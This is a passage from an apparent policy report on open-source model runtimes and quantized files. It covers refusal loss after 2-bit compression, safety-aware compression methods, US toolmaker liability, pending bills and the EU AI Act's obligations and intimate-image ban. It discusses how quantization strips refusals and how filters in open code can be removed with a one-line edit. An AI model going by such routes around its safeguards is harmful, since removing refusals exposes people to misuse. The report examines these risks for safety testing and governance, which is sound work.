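The most useful step is to run the same harmful prompts through the model before and after compression. This can be quick. Patodiya (2026), in *Broken on Arrival*, ran 15 short coding tasks on each of several hundred compressed files, and a typical file took about 30 seconds on one consumer graphics card. At that speed, 320 harmful prompts would take roughly 11 minutes. Testing the 23 compressed versions that bartowski published of one small Qwen model would take about four hours, plus the time to grade the answers. Large models would take much longer.

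A test of that size has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points on a typical refusal rate. It would catch the collapses that Kadadekar found but could miss a drop of two or three points. A publisher short of time could skip the 8-bit and 6-bit files and focus on those at 4 bits and below.

Little evidence suggests that publishers do this. Patodiya tested 305 files from Ollama's official library and found seven that barely worked: six solved none of 164 programming problems, and the other solved six. All seven were 2-bit or 3-bit versions of models with at most 4 billion weights. Two months later, Ollama was still distributing at least five of them unchanged, and it didn't state on its library pages whether anyone had tested a file. A publisher that doesn't notice that a model can't write a one-line function probably hasn't checked what the model refuses. Larger publishers such as Unsloth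 may test refusals privately.

Publishing the result takes almost no effort once somebody has run the test, but few people publish such results for models of any kind. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (2026) found a safety risk assessment for fewer than 10 per cent of about 98,000 models.

Naming the source model and the method takes even less effort, and publishers do better at it. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 of the most downloaded GGUF collections on Hugging Face. For about three quarters of them, an outsider could in principle obtain the source weights and any calibration data. But only 19 of the descriptions gave the publisher's version of llama.cpp, and none fully recorded how the publisher had built it.

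Others need these details to check a conversion by repeating it. The four bartowski collections that Liu and Tsai tried to reproduce were among the better documented, and the llama.cpp version, full-precision file and importance matrix were all available. Even so, they could not rebuild any of the 23 versions of the small Qwen model from its description alone, because they could not tell from the label "Q4_K_M" which layers had received extra bits. When they added a list of those layers, all 23 matched exactly. A publisher could supply this list in a few minutes. A match would show that the conversion was honest, but not that the source model was free of tampering, since a faithful conversion of a tampered model would also match.

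Safety-aware compression takes more work. Chen and colleagues identify the weights that matter most for refusals and adjust only those. On Llama 2 7B, this took 1.2 hours of GPU time and cut compliance with harmful instructions from 42.2 to 1.8 per cent. Al Hakim and colleagues avoid retraining by keeping the critical weights at 16 bits and compressing the rest. *Q-realign* (2026) restores safety during compression in models that have lost it through fine-tuning. No major publisher of GGUF files appears to use any of these methods. One obstacle is that GGUF sets precision for a whole table of weights at a time, so it has no obvious way to keep scattered weights at higher precision.

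Ordinary calibration is already common, and it can make otherwise useless files usable. When Patodiya rebuilt a broken 2-bit coding model with an importance matrix, its score rose from zero to more than 100 of the 164 problems. Sample text that includes refusals might protect refusals in the same way, but this is an open question that would take little effort to test.

The maintainers of quantization software also have some influence here. llama.cpp does not produce its lowest-bit formats without an importance matrix, because the results would be so poor, but its maintainers deliberately exempt Q2_K and the 3-bit formats in which Patodiya found the broken files. They therefore already accept that the software may stop a user from making a bad file. Adding a warning that 2-bit compression can weaken refusals would be a much smaller step.

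## When does US civil law hold a toolmaker liable for what users do?

An American court is unlikely to hold the maker of a general-purpose tool liable for a stranger's misuse of it unless the maker intended the misuse or promoted the tool for it. Maintainers face more legal risk when their own software is carelessly made or defective. No court appears to have held the maintainers of an open-source runtime or quantizer liable on either ground, so lawyers have to reason from older disputes over video recorders, guns and social media.

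An injured person can sue a tool's maintainers on two grounds. The first is secondary liability, which is legal responsibility for a wrong that somebody else committed. The second is that the maintainers themselves acted negligently or supplied a defective product. Much of this law is state law and varies from state to state, so most of the general rules have exceptions somewhere.

### Helping someone else do wrong

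Film studios sued Sony because owners of its Betamax video recorders copied television programmes at home. In *Sony v. Universal City Studios* (1984), the Supreme Court ruled for Sony by five votes to four. Sony knew that some buyers would infringe copyright, but the Court refused to impose liability for selling a product with substantial lawful uses. Most owners recorded a programme to watch it later, which the majority considered fair use.

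In *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), the Court ruled against the toolmakers, although their product again had lawful uses. Grokster and StreamCast gave away file-sharing programs, which people used mostly to copy music and films. The Court held unanimously that a company is liable if it "distributes a device with the object of promoting its use to infringe copyright" (quoted in Ballotpedia's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*). The two companies had courted former users of Napster, an earlier copying service, and earned more from advertising when people copied more. They also hadn't tried to filter out infringing files, but the Court said this would not have made them liable without other evidence of intent. By the same reasoning, leaving a content filter out of a runtime doesn't alone show that its maintainers want people to misuse it.

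Eighteen years later the Court applied similar thinking to violence in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023). A gunman had killed 39 people at an Istanbul nightclub in January 2017, and Islamic State claimed the attack. The family of one victim, Nawras Alassaf, sued Twitter, Google and Facebook under a federal statute that covers anyone who aids a terrorist attack by knowingly giving substantial assistance. The companies knew that the group used their sites, and their algorithms recommended its posts, but the Court ruled unanimously for the companies. It held that aiding and abetting requires taking part in the wrong consciously and culpably, whereas the companies had treated the group's posts like everyone else's. The justices left room for a different result where a supplier provides a routine service in an unusual way, or sells something exceptionally dangerous to people who will obviously use it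 for an attack.

In *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025), Mexico's government alleged that American gun makers kept supplying dealers they knew sold to cartel traffickers. A federal statute blocks most lawsuits over the criminal misuse of guns, so Mexico had to show that the makers had helped dealers break gun laws. Justice Kagan, writing for a unanimous Court, found that Mexico had described indifference to crime, not participation in it. Mexico also objected to pistols with Spanish names and patriotic Mexican designs, but these appealed to lawful buyers as well.

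The Supreme Court set the strictest test for liability on 25 March 2026, when it threw out a $1 billion copyright verdict against Cox, an internet provider. Caselaw Logger's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026) reports that the record companies' monitoring firm had sent Cox 163,148 notices over two years about subscribers who appeared to be infringing. Cox issued warnings and suspended some accounts, which the record companies considered inadequate, according to Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026). A lower court had held Cox liable for supplying a product to people it knew would use it to infringe. Justice Thomas, writing for seven justices, rejected that theory and held that a provider is liable "only if it intended that the provided service be used for infringement" (quoted in Morrison Foerster's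 *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers’ Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement*). A copyright owner can prove this intent by showing that the provider induced the infringement or sold a service tailored to it.

Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but disagreed with the majority's reasons. She would have kept an older test called material contribution, and thought other forms of secondary liability were still possible, according to AIPLA's *Supreme Court Issues Unanimous Decision in Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music* (2026). AIPLA, an association of intellectual property lawyers, had argued for the same position. Under the older test, someone who knew of an infringement and contributed to it substantially could be liable. Her objection is reasonable for a company with account holders it can warn or disconnect. It would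 make little difference to the maintainers of a downloadable runtime, who receive no notices about identified users and cannot disconnect anyone. Ollama's hosted service, Ollama Cloud, is more like Cox.

*Cox* is a copyright decision, so it would bind a court if someone used llama.cpp to reproduce a novel and the novelist sued the maintainers. In a case about a scam or a sexual deepfake, it would be persuasive authority at most. The court would normally start from the common-law rule that a person is liable for knowingly giving substantial assistance or encouragement to another's wrong. But *Taamneh* drew on that same rule, and *Smith & Wesson* followed *Taamneh*. A state court applying its own law may depart from these decisions, though it would need a reason to hold a software project to a stricter standard than a gun maker, particularly since Twitter, the defendant in *Taamneh*, had no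 statutory protection like the one gun makers have.

None of the five projects described earlier looks liable on this basis. llama.cpp and vLLM run almost any compatible model for any purpose, and most of what people do with them is lawful. Ollama also chooses which models go into its official catalogue, but it offers them to everybody on the same terms. The quantizer bartowski would be in a slightly weaker position when converting a model that somebody has altered to stop it refusing requests, because that means choosing to distribute something more likely to help a criminal. Even so, novelists and security researchers want such models, just as lawful buyers wanted the pistols. FaceFusion comes closest to liability, since its maintainers can easily foresee that some users will make sexual images of people who didn't agree to them. But film-makers and satirists also swap faces, and the maintainers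 can foresee misuse without intending it.

Marketing can change whether a toolmaker is liable, even if the code stays the same. Suppose someone forks FaceFusion and advertises the copy with the slogan "undress anyone you know", or bundles llama.cpp with a model trained to write phishing emails and sells it on a fraudsters' forum. The slogan is direct evidence of purpose under *Grokster*, and a court applying ordinary tort law could treat it as encouragement. The original maintainers would not be liable for an advertisement they didn't write.

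Helping individual users can count as evidence, as advertising can. Grokster and StreamCast had also helped users who asked how to play copyrighted films. A maintainer takes a similar risk by fixing a bug for someone who has just explained that the pictures are of a classmate. llama.cpp's promise of "no telemetry, no limits" is different, because many law-abiding people want privacy and unrestricted use.

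### Carelessness by the maintainers themselves

A negligence claim doesn't require intent to cause harm. The injured person has to show that the maintainers owed them a duty of reasonable care, that they failed to meet it, and that this failure caused a kind of harm the law compensates.

For the question of reasonable care, judges often use a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that leaving out a precaution is careless if

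$$B < P \times L$$

where $B$ is the burden of the precaution, $P$ the probability of harm without it and $L$ the size of the loss. Take a warning that Ollama could display when an owner opens it to the network, and suppose that it would cost $2,000 of a programmer's time. If 1,000 owners would close the port on seeing it, and each of them otherwise had a 1 per cent chance of losing $1,000, the warning would prevent $10,000 of expected losses. Leaving it out would then look careless. (The figures are invented.) A filter on every output scores worse, because it costs more, slows down every answer and stops few of the people most determined to do harm, who can remove it.

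A victim of misuse will find it harder to show that the toolmaker owed them a duty of care. Courts generally expect people to take care when their own conduct creates a risk of physical harm, but hesitate to make them responsible for controlling strangers. In *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), New York's highest court held that gun makers did not owe the relatives of people shot by criminals a duty to market guns carefully, because the makers were too remote from the shootings and the number of possible claimants was very large. The maintainers of a text-generation engine are at least as remote from a scam that a user commits with it.

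Maintainers could also argue that the user's crime broke the chain of causation, but a careless person usually remains liable if the risk of that very crime is what made the conduct careless. A locksmith who leaves a customer's front door open can't escape liability by blaming the burglar. An intruder using an exposed Ollama server is like the burglar, because closing the port is meant to keep strangers out. But no particular crime would have led a careful maintainer of llama.cpp to refuse to publish a text engine.

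The claimant also normally has to prove that the harm wouldn't have happened anyway, which is difficult when a scammer could have switched to another runtime. Victims of sexual deepfakes may not even know which program made the image.

Negligence fits llama.cpp's memory flaws much better. If the project did close Tokarev and Itach's reports without a fix, the danger was foreseeable. But an attack on a model server mostly costs its victims money, and many states, with varying exceptions, don't allow negligence claims for purely financial loss. A company that loses a day's business to an outage might recover nothing, though this rule wouldn't block a claim by a hospital patient whom the outage physically injured.

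A person who volunteers help can be liable for giving it carelessly, at least when someone suffers physical harm, so working unpaid isn't a defence in itself. The federal Volunteer Protection Act of 1997 shields individual volunteers for nonprofit organisations from ordinary negligence claims, but it doesn't protect the organisation or excuse gross negligence. The Act might help an unpaid contributor to vLLM, which belongs to a nonprofit foundation, but probably not someone who contributes to a company's project. In practice, a claimant's lawyer would sue Hugging Face or Ollama's company before a hobbyist, because a company can pay damages.

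### Is a free download a product?

Product liability makes commercial suppliers responsible for injuries their defective products cause, even to people who never bought them. If the defect is a manufacturing error in a single item, the victim doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless. If it is a bad design or a missing warning, the victim often has to show that a reasonable alternative would have reduced the danger.

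It is unclear whether software counts as a product under product liability law. Courts often follow the American Law Institute's summaries of the law. In 1998, the Institute defined a product as tangible personal property, and included other things only when people distribute and use them much as they do such property. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopaedia of mushrooms. A federal appeals court held that the ideas in the book weren't a product, but suggested in passing that software might be one if it failed to do what it was designed to do.

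The best-known AI ruling is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). A mother sued the company behind a chatbot app after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. Judge Anne Conway, in a federal court in Florida, treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as the lack of proper age checks, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. She was ruling on a motion to dismiss, so she assumed that the mother's allegations were true. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before a jury had tested those allegations. The decision is therefore a modest precedent. It also concerned a finished consumer service run by a company that could see its users' conversations.

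The distinction between a product's design and the ideas it conveys would still matter for runtimes. A use-after-free error in llama-server concerns only how the program works. A model that stops refusing dangerous requests after someone compresses its weights to 2 bits each is harder to classify, because the complaint is about what the model writes but the cause is a flaw in the compression.

Giving a product away doesn't necessarily avoid liability either. The American Law Institute's rules cover free products when a business uses them to promote other commercial activity. That describes Ollama's desktop program, which introduces users to a paid cloud service, better than it describes bartowski's uploads. llama.cpp falls in between, because its parent company sells hosted inference but doesn't need llama.cpp to do so.

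The component-part rule is also relevant to engines. A company that makes a part is liable only if the part itself is defective, or if the company played a substantial role in building it into a product and the combination was defective. llama.cpp's maintainers could be liable for a memory error in any application that includes the faulty code. They wouldn't be liable merely because an app developer connected the engine to an uncensored model and marketed the result to children. Judge Conway let the claim against Google go forward partly because the mother alleged that Google had helped integrate its model into the chatbot. A company that adapts vLLM for one customer's product, as Inferact might, would be closer to Google's alleged role than volunteers who publish a library.

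The table sets out the most plausible negligence or product claim for each project.

| Project | Most plausible claim | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| llama.cpp | Maintainers left a reported memory flaw unpatched | Losses would be mostly financial, and no attack has come to light |
| vLLM | A flaw in the engine exposed the records of an operator's customers | The operator controls access to the server and may have failed to update it |
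| Ollama | The documentation explains how to open the port but gives no warning | The owner changed a safe default |
| bartowski | A 2-bit file had lost its refusals and carried no warning | A model file may count as information, and the publisher may not count as a business |
| FaceFusion | The design makes it easy to put a stranger's face into a sexual video | The user commits the wrong, and the victim must show that a safer design would have stopped it |

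### What an "as is" licence covers

llama.cpp and Ollama use the MIT licence, a few short paragraphs which provide the software "as is" and state that "in no event shall the authors or copyright holders be liable". vLLM's Apache licence has a similar clause, with an exception for liability that the law doesn't allow anyone to exclude, such as for deliberate or grossly negligent acts.

Such a clause works by agreement. Someone who uses the code accepts its terms, and so gives up most claims against its authors. A woman whose face appears in a faked sexual video hasn't accepted those terms, and the FaceFusion user who made the video can't waive her rights for her, just as a driver can't waive a pedestrian's right to sue the car maker.

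Even against users, the clause is weaker than it looks. In *Specht v. Netscape* (2002), an appeals court refused to hold people to terms they would have seen only by scrolling below the download button for a free program. Users could raise the same objection to a one-line installer that displays no licence. Courts also tend to disregard disclaimers when a new product causes bodily injury. The clause therefore mainly protects against users' claims for financial loss, which is the usual kind of loss when a server crashes or leaks data.

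This leaves many victims with weak claims. The owner of an exposed server may have good evidence that a warning was missing but has probably accepted the licence. The people who receive scam emails from that server haven't accepted it, but a criminal, rather than the maintainers, directly harmed them. The customers of a company that runs llama-server may have the best claim if their records leak through a bug, because they haven't accepted the licence and the bug is in the maintainers' own code. They would still have to show a loss that negligence law compensates.

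### Does Section 230 fit software on a laptop?

Websites in the United States rely on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which bars courts from treating the provider of an "interactive computer service" as the publisher of information that someone else provided. Ollama's maintainers might hope to use it when a user's model writes something defamatory.

Makers of local software can meet Section 230's definition of an "interactive computer service", which includes makers of software that gives multiple users access to a server. In *Zango v. Kaspersky* (2009), a federal appeals court applied the definition to an antivirus company whose program ran on customers' own computers, because the program connected them to the company's update servers. The court was deciding a claim under a separate part of Section 230 that protects blocking tools, but the definition is the same. Ollama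 could make a similar argument about the servers from which it delivers models. vLLM also fits the wording, since its purpose is to let many people use one server, even though someone else owns the server. A copy of llama.cpp running on a laptop with the network switched off fits poorly because it gives nobody access to a server.

Somebody else must also have provided the information. A company that trained a model will struggle to show this about the model's answers. During argument in another case in 2023, Justice Gorsuch suggested that AI-generated text would fall outside the protection, though the Court never decided the point. The maintainers of a runtime have a better argument, because they didn't write the prompt or train the model. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), an appeals court held that a service loses protection when it contributes materially to what makes the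 content unlawful. FaceFusion's maintainers have a weaker argument under that rule, because a user supplies two lawful pictures and the tool's swap produces the unlawful one. The maintainers would reply that the tool is neutral and that the user chose the faces.

Section 230 wouldn't protect maintainers from most of the plausible claims, because those claims don't treat them as publishers. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), parents sued over an app that let users display their speed on a photograph, after their sons died in a high-speed crash. The appeals court allowed the case to proceed because the complaint concerned the app's design rather than anything a user had posted. A complaint about a memory error or a missing warning about an open port would also concern design. Section 230 also excludes intellectual property claims, so it wouldn't protect maintainers from claims over copied novels.

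As a host, Hugging Face can make the usual argument that other people provide the files on its hub, but the person who made a compressed file can't make that argument about that file.

### Do the pending federal bills cover runtimes?

The Trump administration has embraced lawsuits as a way to enforce AI safety. In *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, Eastland (2026) expects disputes over who pays. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that experts doubt current law covers AI agents that act on their own. Members of Congress have responded with several bills, mostly targeting companies that train very large models.

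The clearest example is the FRONTIER Act, a bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, that was introduced on 23 July 2026 (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). It defines a frontier developer as an entity that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Only frontier developers that have revenues above $50 million and have spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years must publish a safety framework and pay for an annual audit.

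A common estimate of training computation is six operations for every weight and every token of training text. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, comes out at

$$6 \times (405 \times 10^{9}) \times (15.6 \times 10^{12}) \approx 3.8 \times 10^{25}$$

or 38 per cent of the threshold. Compressing it is trivial by comparison. Even at 100 operations for each weight, simple rounding would take about $4 \times 10^{13}$, roughly a trillionth of the training. The bill does count later fine-tuning towards a model's total, so someone who retrained a frontier model while compressing it might have an awkward question to answer, but ordinary conversion isn't training.

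The definition of "deploy" is much broader. It includes making a frontier model available to others for use, copying or combination with other software, which would cover bartowski uploading a compressed copy. That has no practical effect while the duties fall on large developers. The bill lets officials raise the computing and spending thresholds but not lower them, so they couldn't extend the duties to smaller developers that way. The bill also excludes from "catastrophic risk" any harm from a model combined with other software if the model didn't materially contribute to the harm. This protects the model's developer when the other software is at fault, but it doesn't create a claim against whoever wrote that software.

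Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of a second bill, the SAFE AI Act, on 19 November. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes safety frameworks and incident reports for "frontier labs", with civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models. Targeted News Service reported that the sponsors released draft text on 2 December. Their stated targets don't include people who write software for running models, although an emergency order against an open-weight model would be hard to enforce against copies already on people's machines.

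Trahan has also drafted a liability bill, the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers when their agents cause harm, according to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. Whether the bill would cover runtime maintainers depends on who counts as a developer. Senators John Thune and Ted Cruz, both Republicans, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, have discussed a duty of care to prevent catastrophic risks, but only for the most advanced models, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

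The older AI LEAD Act would go further towards strict liability, meaning liability without proof of carelessness. Senator Dick Durbin introduced it in the U.S. Senate as *S. 2937* on 29 September 2025. According to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, it would allow claims for defective design, missing warnings, broken express warranties and unreasonably dangerous defects. It defines a developer as anyone who "designs, codes, produces, owns, or substantially modifies a covered product", for their own use or a third party's, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section*. The definition has no computing or spending threshold.

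A bare runtime might fall outside the bill, because an engine with no model loaded is arguably just software that an AI system works with. An Ollama package that combines a model, a template and settings looks more like a covered product, as does a compressed model. A 2-bit conversion that removes most refusals would be a substantial modification in the ordinary sense of the term. The bill could therefore expose an individual who uploads model files to more liability than the maintainers of the engine that runs them. It also has a title on unconscionable limits on liability, which might weaken some "as is" clauses.

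Two further proposals could affect people who run models as well as those who build them. Graham (2026) reports in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* that Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy want to make both the developers and the operators of AI agents liable for hacking. "Operator" more naturally describes someone who connects a local model to other programs than someone who wrote the runtime. Mondaq's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* describes a draft called the Trump America AI Act, which would impose a duty of care on developers and deployers to prevent foreseeable harm and would repeal Section 230 after two years. Repeal would hurt Hugging Face far more than llama.cpp because Hugging Face is a host.

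Any of these bills that Congress hasn't passed will lapse when the current session ends in early January 2027. Democrats will then control both chambers, and *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that they are preparing new legislation on company liability. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act and a rival draft from Anthropic would both override state laws on frontier AI, including California's and New York's, while leaving child safety and some other laws in place. The wording of those exceptions matters more to toolmakers than the state laws that would be overridden, because the claims they realistically face come from general state tort law.

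### Is code protected speech?

Maintainers could also challenge a new law or a damages award under the First Amendment. Since *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), courts have treated civil damages as government action that can violate freedom of speech.

Source code has some protection as speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a professor wanted to publish encryption programs on his website despite export controls, and an appeals court held that code is protected because programmers use it to exchange ideas. People use llama.cpp's public repository this way when they read the code, comment on it and learn from it, but they can also run the code without reading it. *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) concerned a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs. The appeals court agreed that the program was speech but upheld an order against posting it, because the law targeted what the program did,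 not what it expressed. The government needs a substantial reason for such a law, and the law can't restrict much more speech than necessary.

A ban on publishing runtimes would probably fail that test, because it would suppress a huge amount of lawful work to stop a small share of users. A duty to repair known memory errors would probably pass. A required warning about open ports is less certain to pass. Courts readily let governments require plain factual statements in commercial advertising, but that rule fits a company promoting Ollama better than a hobbyist publishing free code.

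Weights are harder to classify as speech than source code. Researchers share, study and build on them, which supports treating them as information. But nobody can learn an idea by reading 8 billion numbers, as a programmer can by reading a function. The value of weights comes almost entirely from running them, so a court that accepted them as speech might still allow regulation of their effects, as in *Corley*. Whether a model's outputs are speech is a separate question. In *Garcia*, Judge Conway said she was not prepared, at that early stage, to hold that the chatbot's words were speech.

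These arguments would do little to protect someone who markets a tool for crime. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), relatives of three murder victims sued the publisher of a contract-killing manual that the murderer had followed closely. For the purposes of the motion, the publisher conceded that it had intended to help criminals. The appeals court held that the First Amendment did not bar the lawsuit, even though the product was a book.

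## What does the EU AI Act require of open-source toolmakers?

The EU AI Act requires almost nothing of people who give away a bare runtime, but more of people who publish a finished AI application, even a free one. Regulators enforce it with fines and orders, and can act before anyone gets hurt, whereas American tort law depends on an injured person bringing a claim.

The Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, puts most of its duties on providers. A provider develops an AI system or a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name, whether or not it charges for it. A deployer uses an AI system professionally, so private users have no deployer's duties. American companies that offer their software in Europe also count as providers. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for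 certain AI systems* (2026), the Act can apply even where only a system's output reaches the EU, but not solely because of use that the provider couldn't foresee or didn't authorise.

### Component, model or system?

Under the Act, an AI system works out from its inputs how to generate outputs such as content, predictions or decisions. A runtime without weights can't do this. For example, llama.cpp can't answer a question until someone loads a model. A runtime combined with a model and a chat window is an AI system.

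A general-purpose AI model is one that can do a wide range of tasks. The European Commission's working test is whether training took more than $10^{23}$ computing operations and whether the model can generate language, or images or video from text. At an estimated six operations per weight per token, training Llama 3.1 8B on roughly 15 trillion tokens took about $7.2 \times 10^{23}$ operations, so it meets the test. Llama 2 7B, at about $8.4 \times 10^{22}$, falls just short. A runtime isn't trained, so it can't be a general-purpose model.

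The remaining category, components, includes software, data, models, tools and services. llama.cpp's engine and a file of compressed weights are both components.

The boundary between a component and a system is unclear. The transparency guidelines exempt open-source components from the Act's transparency duties if they "do not constitute in themselves (in part or in whole) an AI system". Read literally, the words in brackets could cancel the exemption, because every engine is part of some AI system. A more sensible reading is that nobody can escape the duties by calling a working application a component. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the point. The guidelines aren't binding, though they are final. The European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) delayed their effect until formal adoption, and the European Commission's *Guidelines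 on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), a web page last updated in November, describes them as adopted.

### What the exemption for components does

Suppose a bank builds llama.cpp into software that decides who can borrow. The Act treats judging a person's creditworthiness as high-risk. Article 25(4), reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 25*, requires the provider of a high-risk system and anyone who supplies a part of it to sign a written agreement specifying what information, technical access and other help the supplier will give. People who publish tools or components under a free and open-source licence don't have to sign one, unless the component is a general-purpose model.

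The exemption makes sense for llama.cpp, whose maintainers can't sign agreements with banks they have never heard of. Recital 89 of the Act encourages developers of free tools to do something easier, which is to adopt common documentation practices such as model cards and data sheets. For a quantizer, this could mean publishing refusal rates before and after compression. Recitals explain the Act's articles but don't create duties, so a quantizer can't be fined for leaving these rates out.

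The exemption became more valuable in July 2026, when the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act so that breaking Article 25(4) can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. But the regulation also postponed the duty, which does not yet apply to anyone. It begins on 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as hiring and credit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

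The Act also obliges the Commission to write guidelines on Article 25, which covers the AI value chain. The European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* reposts the Commission's plans for 2026, which include guidance on high-risk classification and transparency. It is unclear whether the value chain guidelines have appeared. For now, the passage on components in the transparency guidelines is the closest thing runtime maintainers have to an official answer.

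### Free systems, and when money changes the answer

Article 2(12) exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences from the Act unless they are high-risk, fall under one of the Act's bans, or are subject to transparency duties under Article 50. Those duties cover chatbots and systems that generate text, images, audio or video.

The exceptions to the open-source exemption in Article 2(12) cover most of what the Act regulates in AI systems. The developer of a free spam filter gains little from it beyond not having to support AI training for staff. The developer of a free image generator gains even less, because the transparency duties still apply.

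Toolmakers can lose even this limited exemption by charging money. The European Commission's *Recital 103* withholds the open-source exceptions from components that somebody sells or monetises in other ways, including through paid technical support or related services on a software platform. Using people's personal data also counts as monetisation, unless the only purpose is to improve the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. Publishing a component on an open repository doesn't count in itself, and neither do transactions between microenterprises, which have fewer than ten staff and a turnover or balance sheet of no more than €2 million.

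It is unclear how closely the paid service must relate to the free component, and this matters for most of the larger projects. llama.cpp's maintainers can argue that nobody needs Hugging Face's hosted inference to use the engine, and vLLM's maintainers can argue that a foundation, not Inferact, owns the project. Ollama has the weakest case because the same company offers both the free program and the paid cloud service under one name. Donations aren't on the list, so those to vLLM probably wouldn't matter.

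A runtime that lost the open-source exemption would still be a component rather than an AI system. The main consequence would be that its maintainers would have to sign written agreements with providers of high-risk systems from December 2027.

### When does a toolmaker become a provider?

The most common way to become a provider is to publish a working application under one's own name. The transparency guidelines give the example of a company that offers a chatbot or image generator that people can use without modifying it or adding components. That company is a provider even if it charges nothing and didn't train the underlying model.

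An unpaid hobbyist may have a defence that a company doesn't, because "placing on the market" in the Act means supplying something in the course of a commercial activity (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026, a marked-up copy of the Act). But a person can also be a provider by "putting into service" a system, which includes supplying it directly to a deployer for first use. That definition doesn't mention commerce, so a hobbyist would be unwise to rely on being unpaid.

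Under Article 25(1), someone also becomes the provider of another developer's system if they put their own name on a high-risk system, substantially modify one, or give an ordinary system a high-risk purpose. If a recruitment firm turned Ollama into a program for ranking job applicants, the firm would become the provider of that version. Ollama's company would normally have to help the firm with documentation and testing, but it can avoid this by stating clearly that nobody may turn its software into a high-risk system, and one sentence in the software's documentation could be enough.

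Modifying a general-purpose model has its own threshold, which the Commission set in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). The person who modifies the model becomes a provider if

$$C_{\text{modification}} > \tfrac{1}{3}\,C_{\text{original}}$$

where $C$ is the number of computing operations used in training. If the original figure is unknown and impossible to estimate, the law firm Freshfields explains, the threshold is a third of $10^{23}$ operations. For models with systemic risk, meaning the most capable ones, it is a third of $10^{25}$.

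Quantizing alone could not realistically reach this. For Llama 3.1 8B the threshold is about $2.4 \times 10^{23}$ operations. Suppose a quantizer builds an importance matrix by running a million tokens of sample text through the model. At two operations per weight per token, this takes

$$2 \times (8 \times 10^{9}) \times 10^{6} = 1.6 \times 10^{16}$$

operations, or one fifteen-millionth of the threshold. Methods that retrain the model while compressing it don't come close either. The safety repair by Chen and colleagues took 1.2 hours of GPU time. Even at $10^{15}$ operations a second, that is about $4.3 \times 10^{18}$ operations, roughly one eight-thousandth of the lower fallback threshold. To cross the line with Llama 3.1 8B, someone would have to train it on another 5 trillion tokens.

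The Commission doesn't seem to have addressed quantization by name, so this conclusion is inferred from the arithmetic. One possible objection is that compute is a poor measure of some changes. Freshfields describes the underlying idea as a significant change in a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and a 2-bit conversion can remove many refusals with almost no compute. But the European Commission's *General FAQ* reserves provider status for exceptional cases and ties it to the one-third figure, so a regulator would struggle to treat an ordinary GGUF file as a new model. Someone who did cross the threshold would have to document only the modification.

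### The ban on intimate-image generators

Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that make realistic intimate images, video or audio of identifiable people without their explicit consent. It has also banned systems that make child sexual abuse material, including material other than still images. Article 2(12) does not exempt open-source systems from either ban.

A provider breaks the ban by releasing a system intended for such material. A provider without that intent also breaks it if the system's design, training, capabilities or interface makes the material "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome, without requiring significant technical modification", and the provider has not included reasonable and adequate safeguards that reliably prevent this and correct any observed or reported misuse. The ban is much stricter on missing filters than *Grokster*.

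The amending regulation lists measures a provider might take, such as cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and outputs, and acting on complaints. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce the chance of it. They must also withstand foreseeable attempts to bypass them, unless those attempts involve significant technical modification.

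For open-source projects, much depends on what counts as "significant". Deleting one line of a script is trivial for a programmer and easy for anyone with a video tutorial, but many users would never try it. If a one-line edit isn't significant, almost no filter in open code would be adequate, but if it is, a superficial filter might protect the maintainers. The regulation eases this problem slightly by allowing for "open-source releases" when it describes how a provider should respond to misuse. Maintainers can't recall old copies, but they can fix the next version. Anyone who publishes a fork without the filter would be responsible for it.

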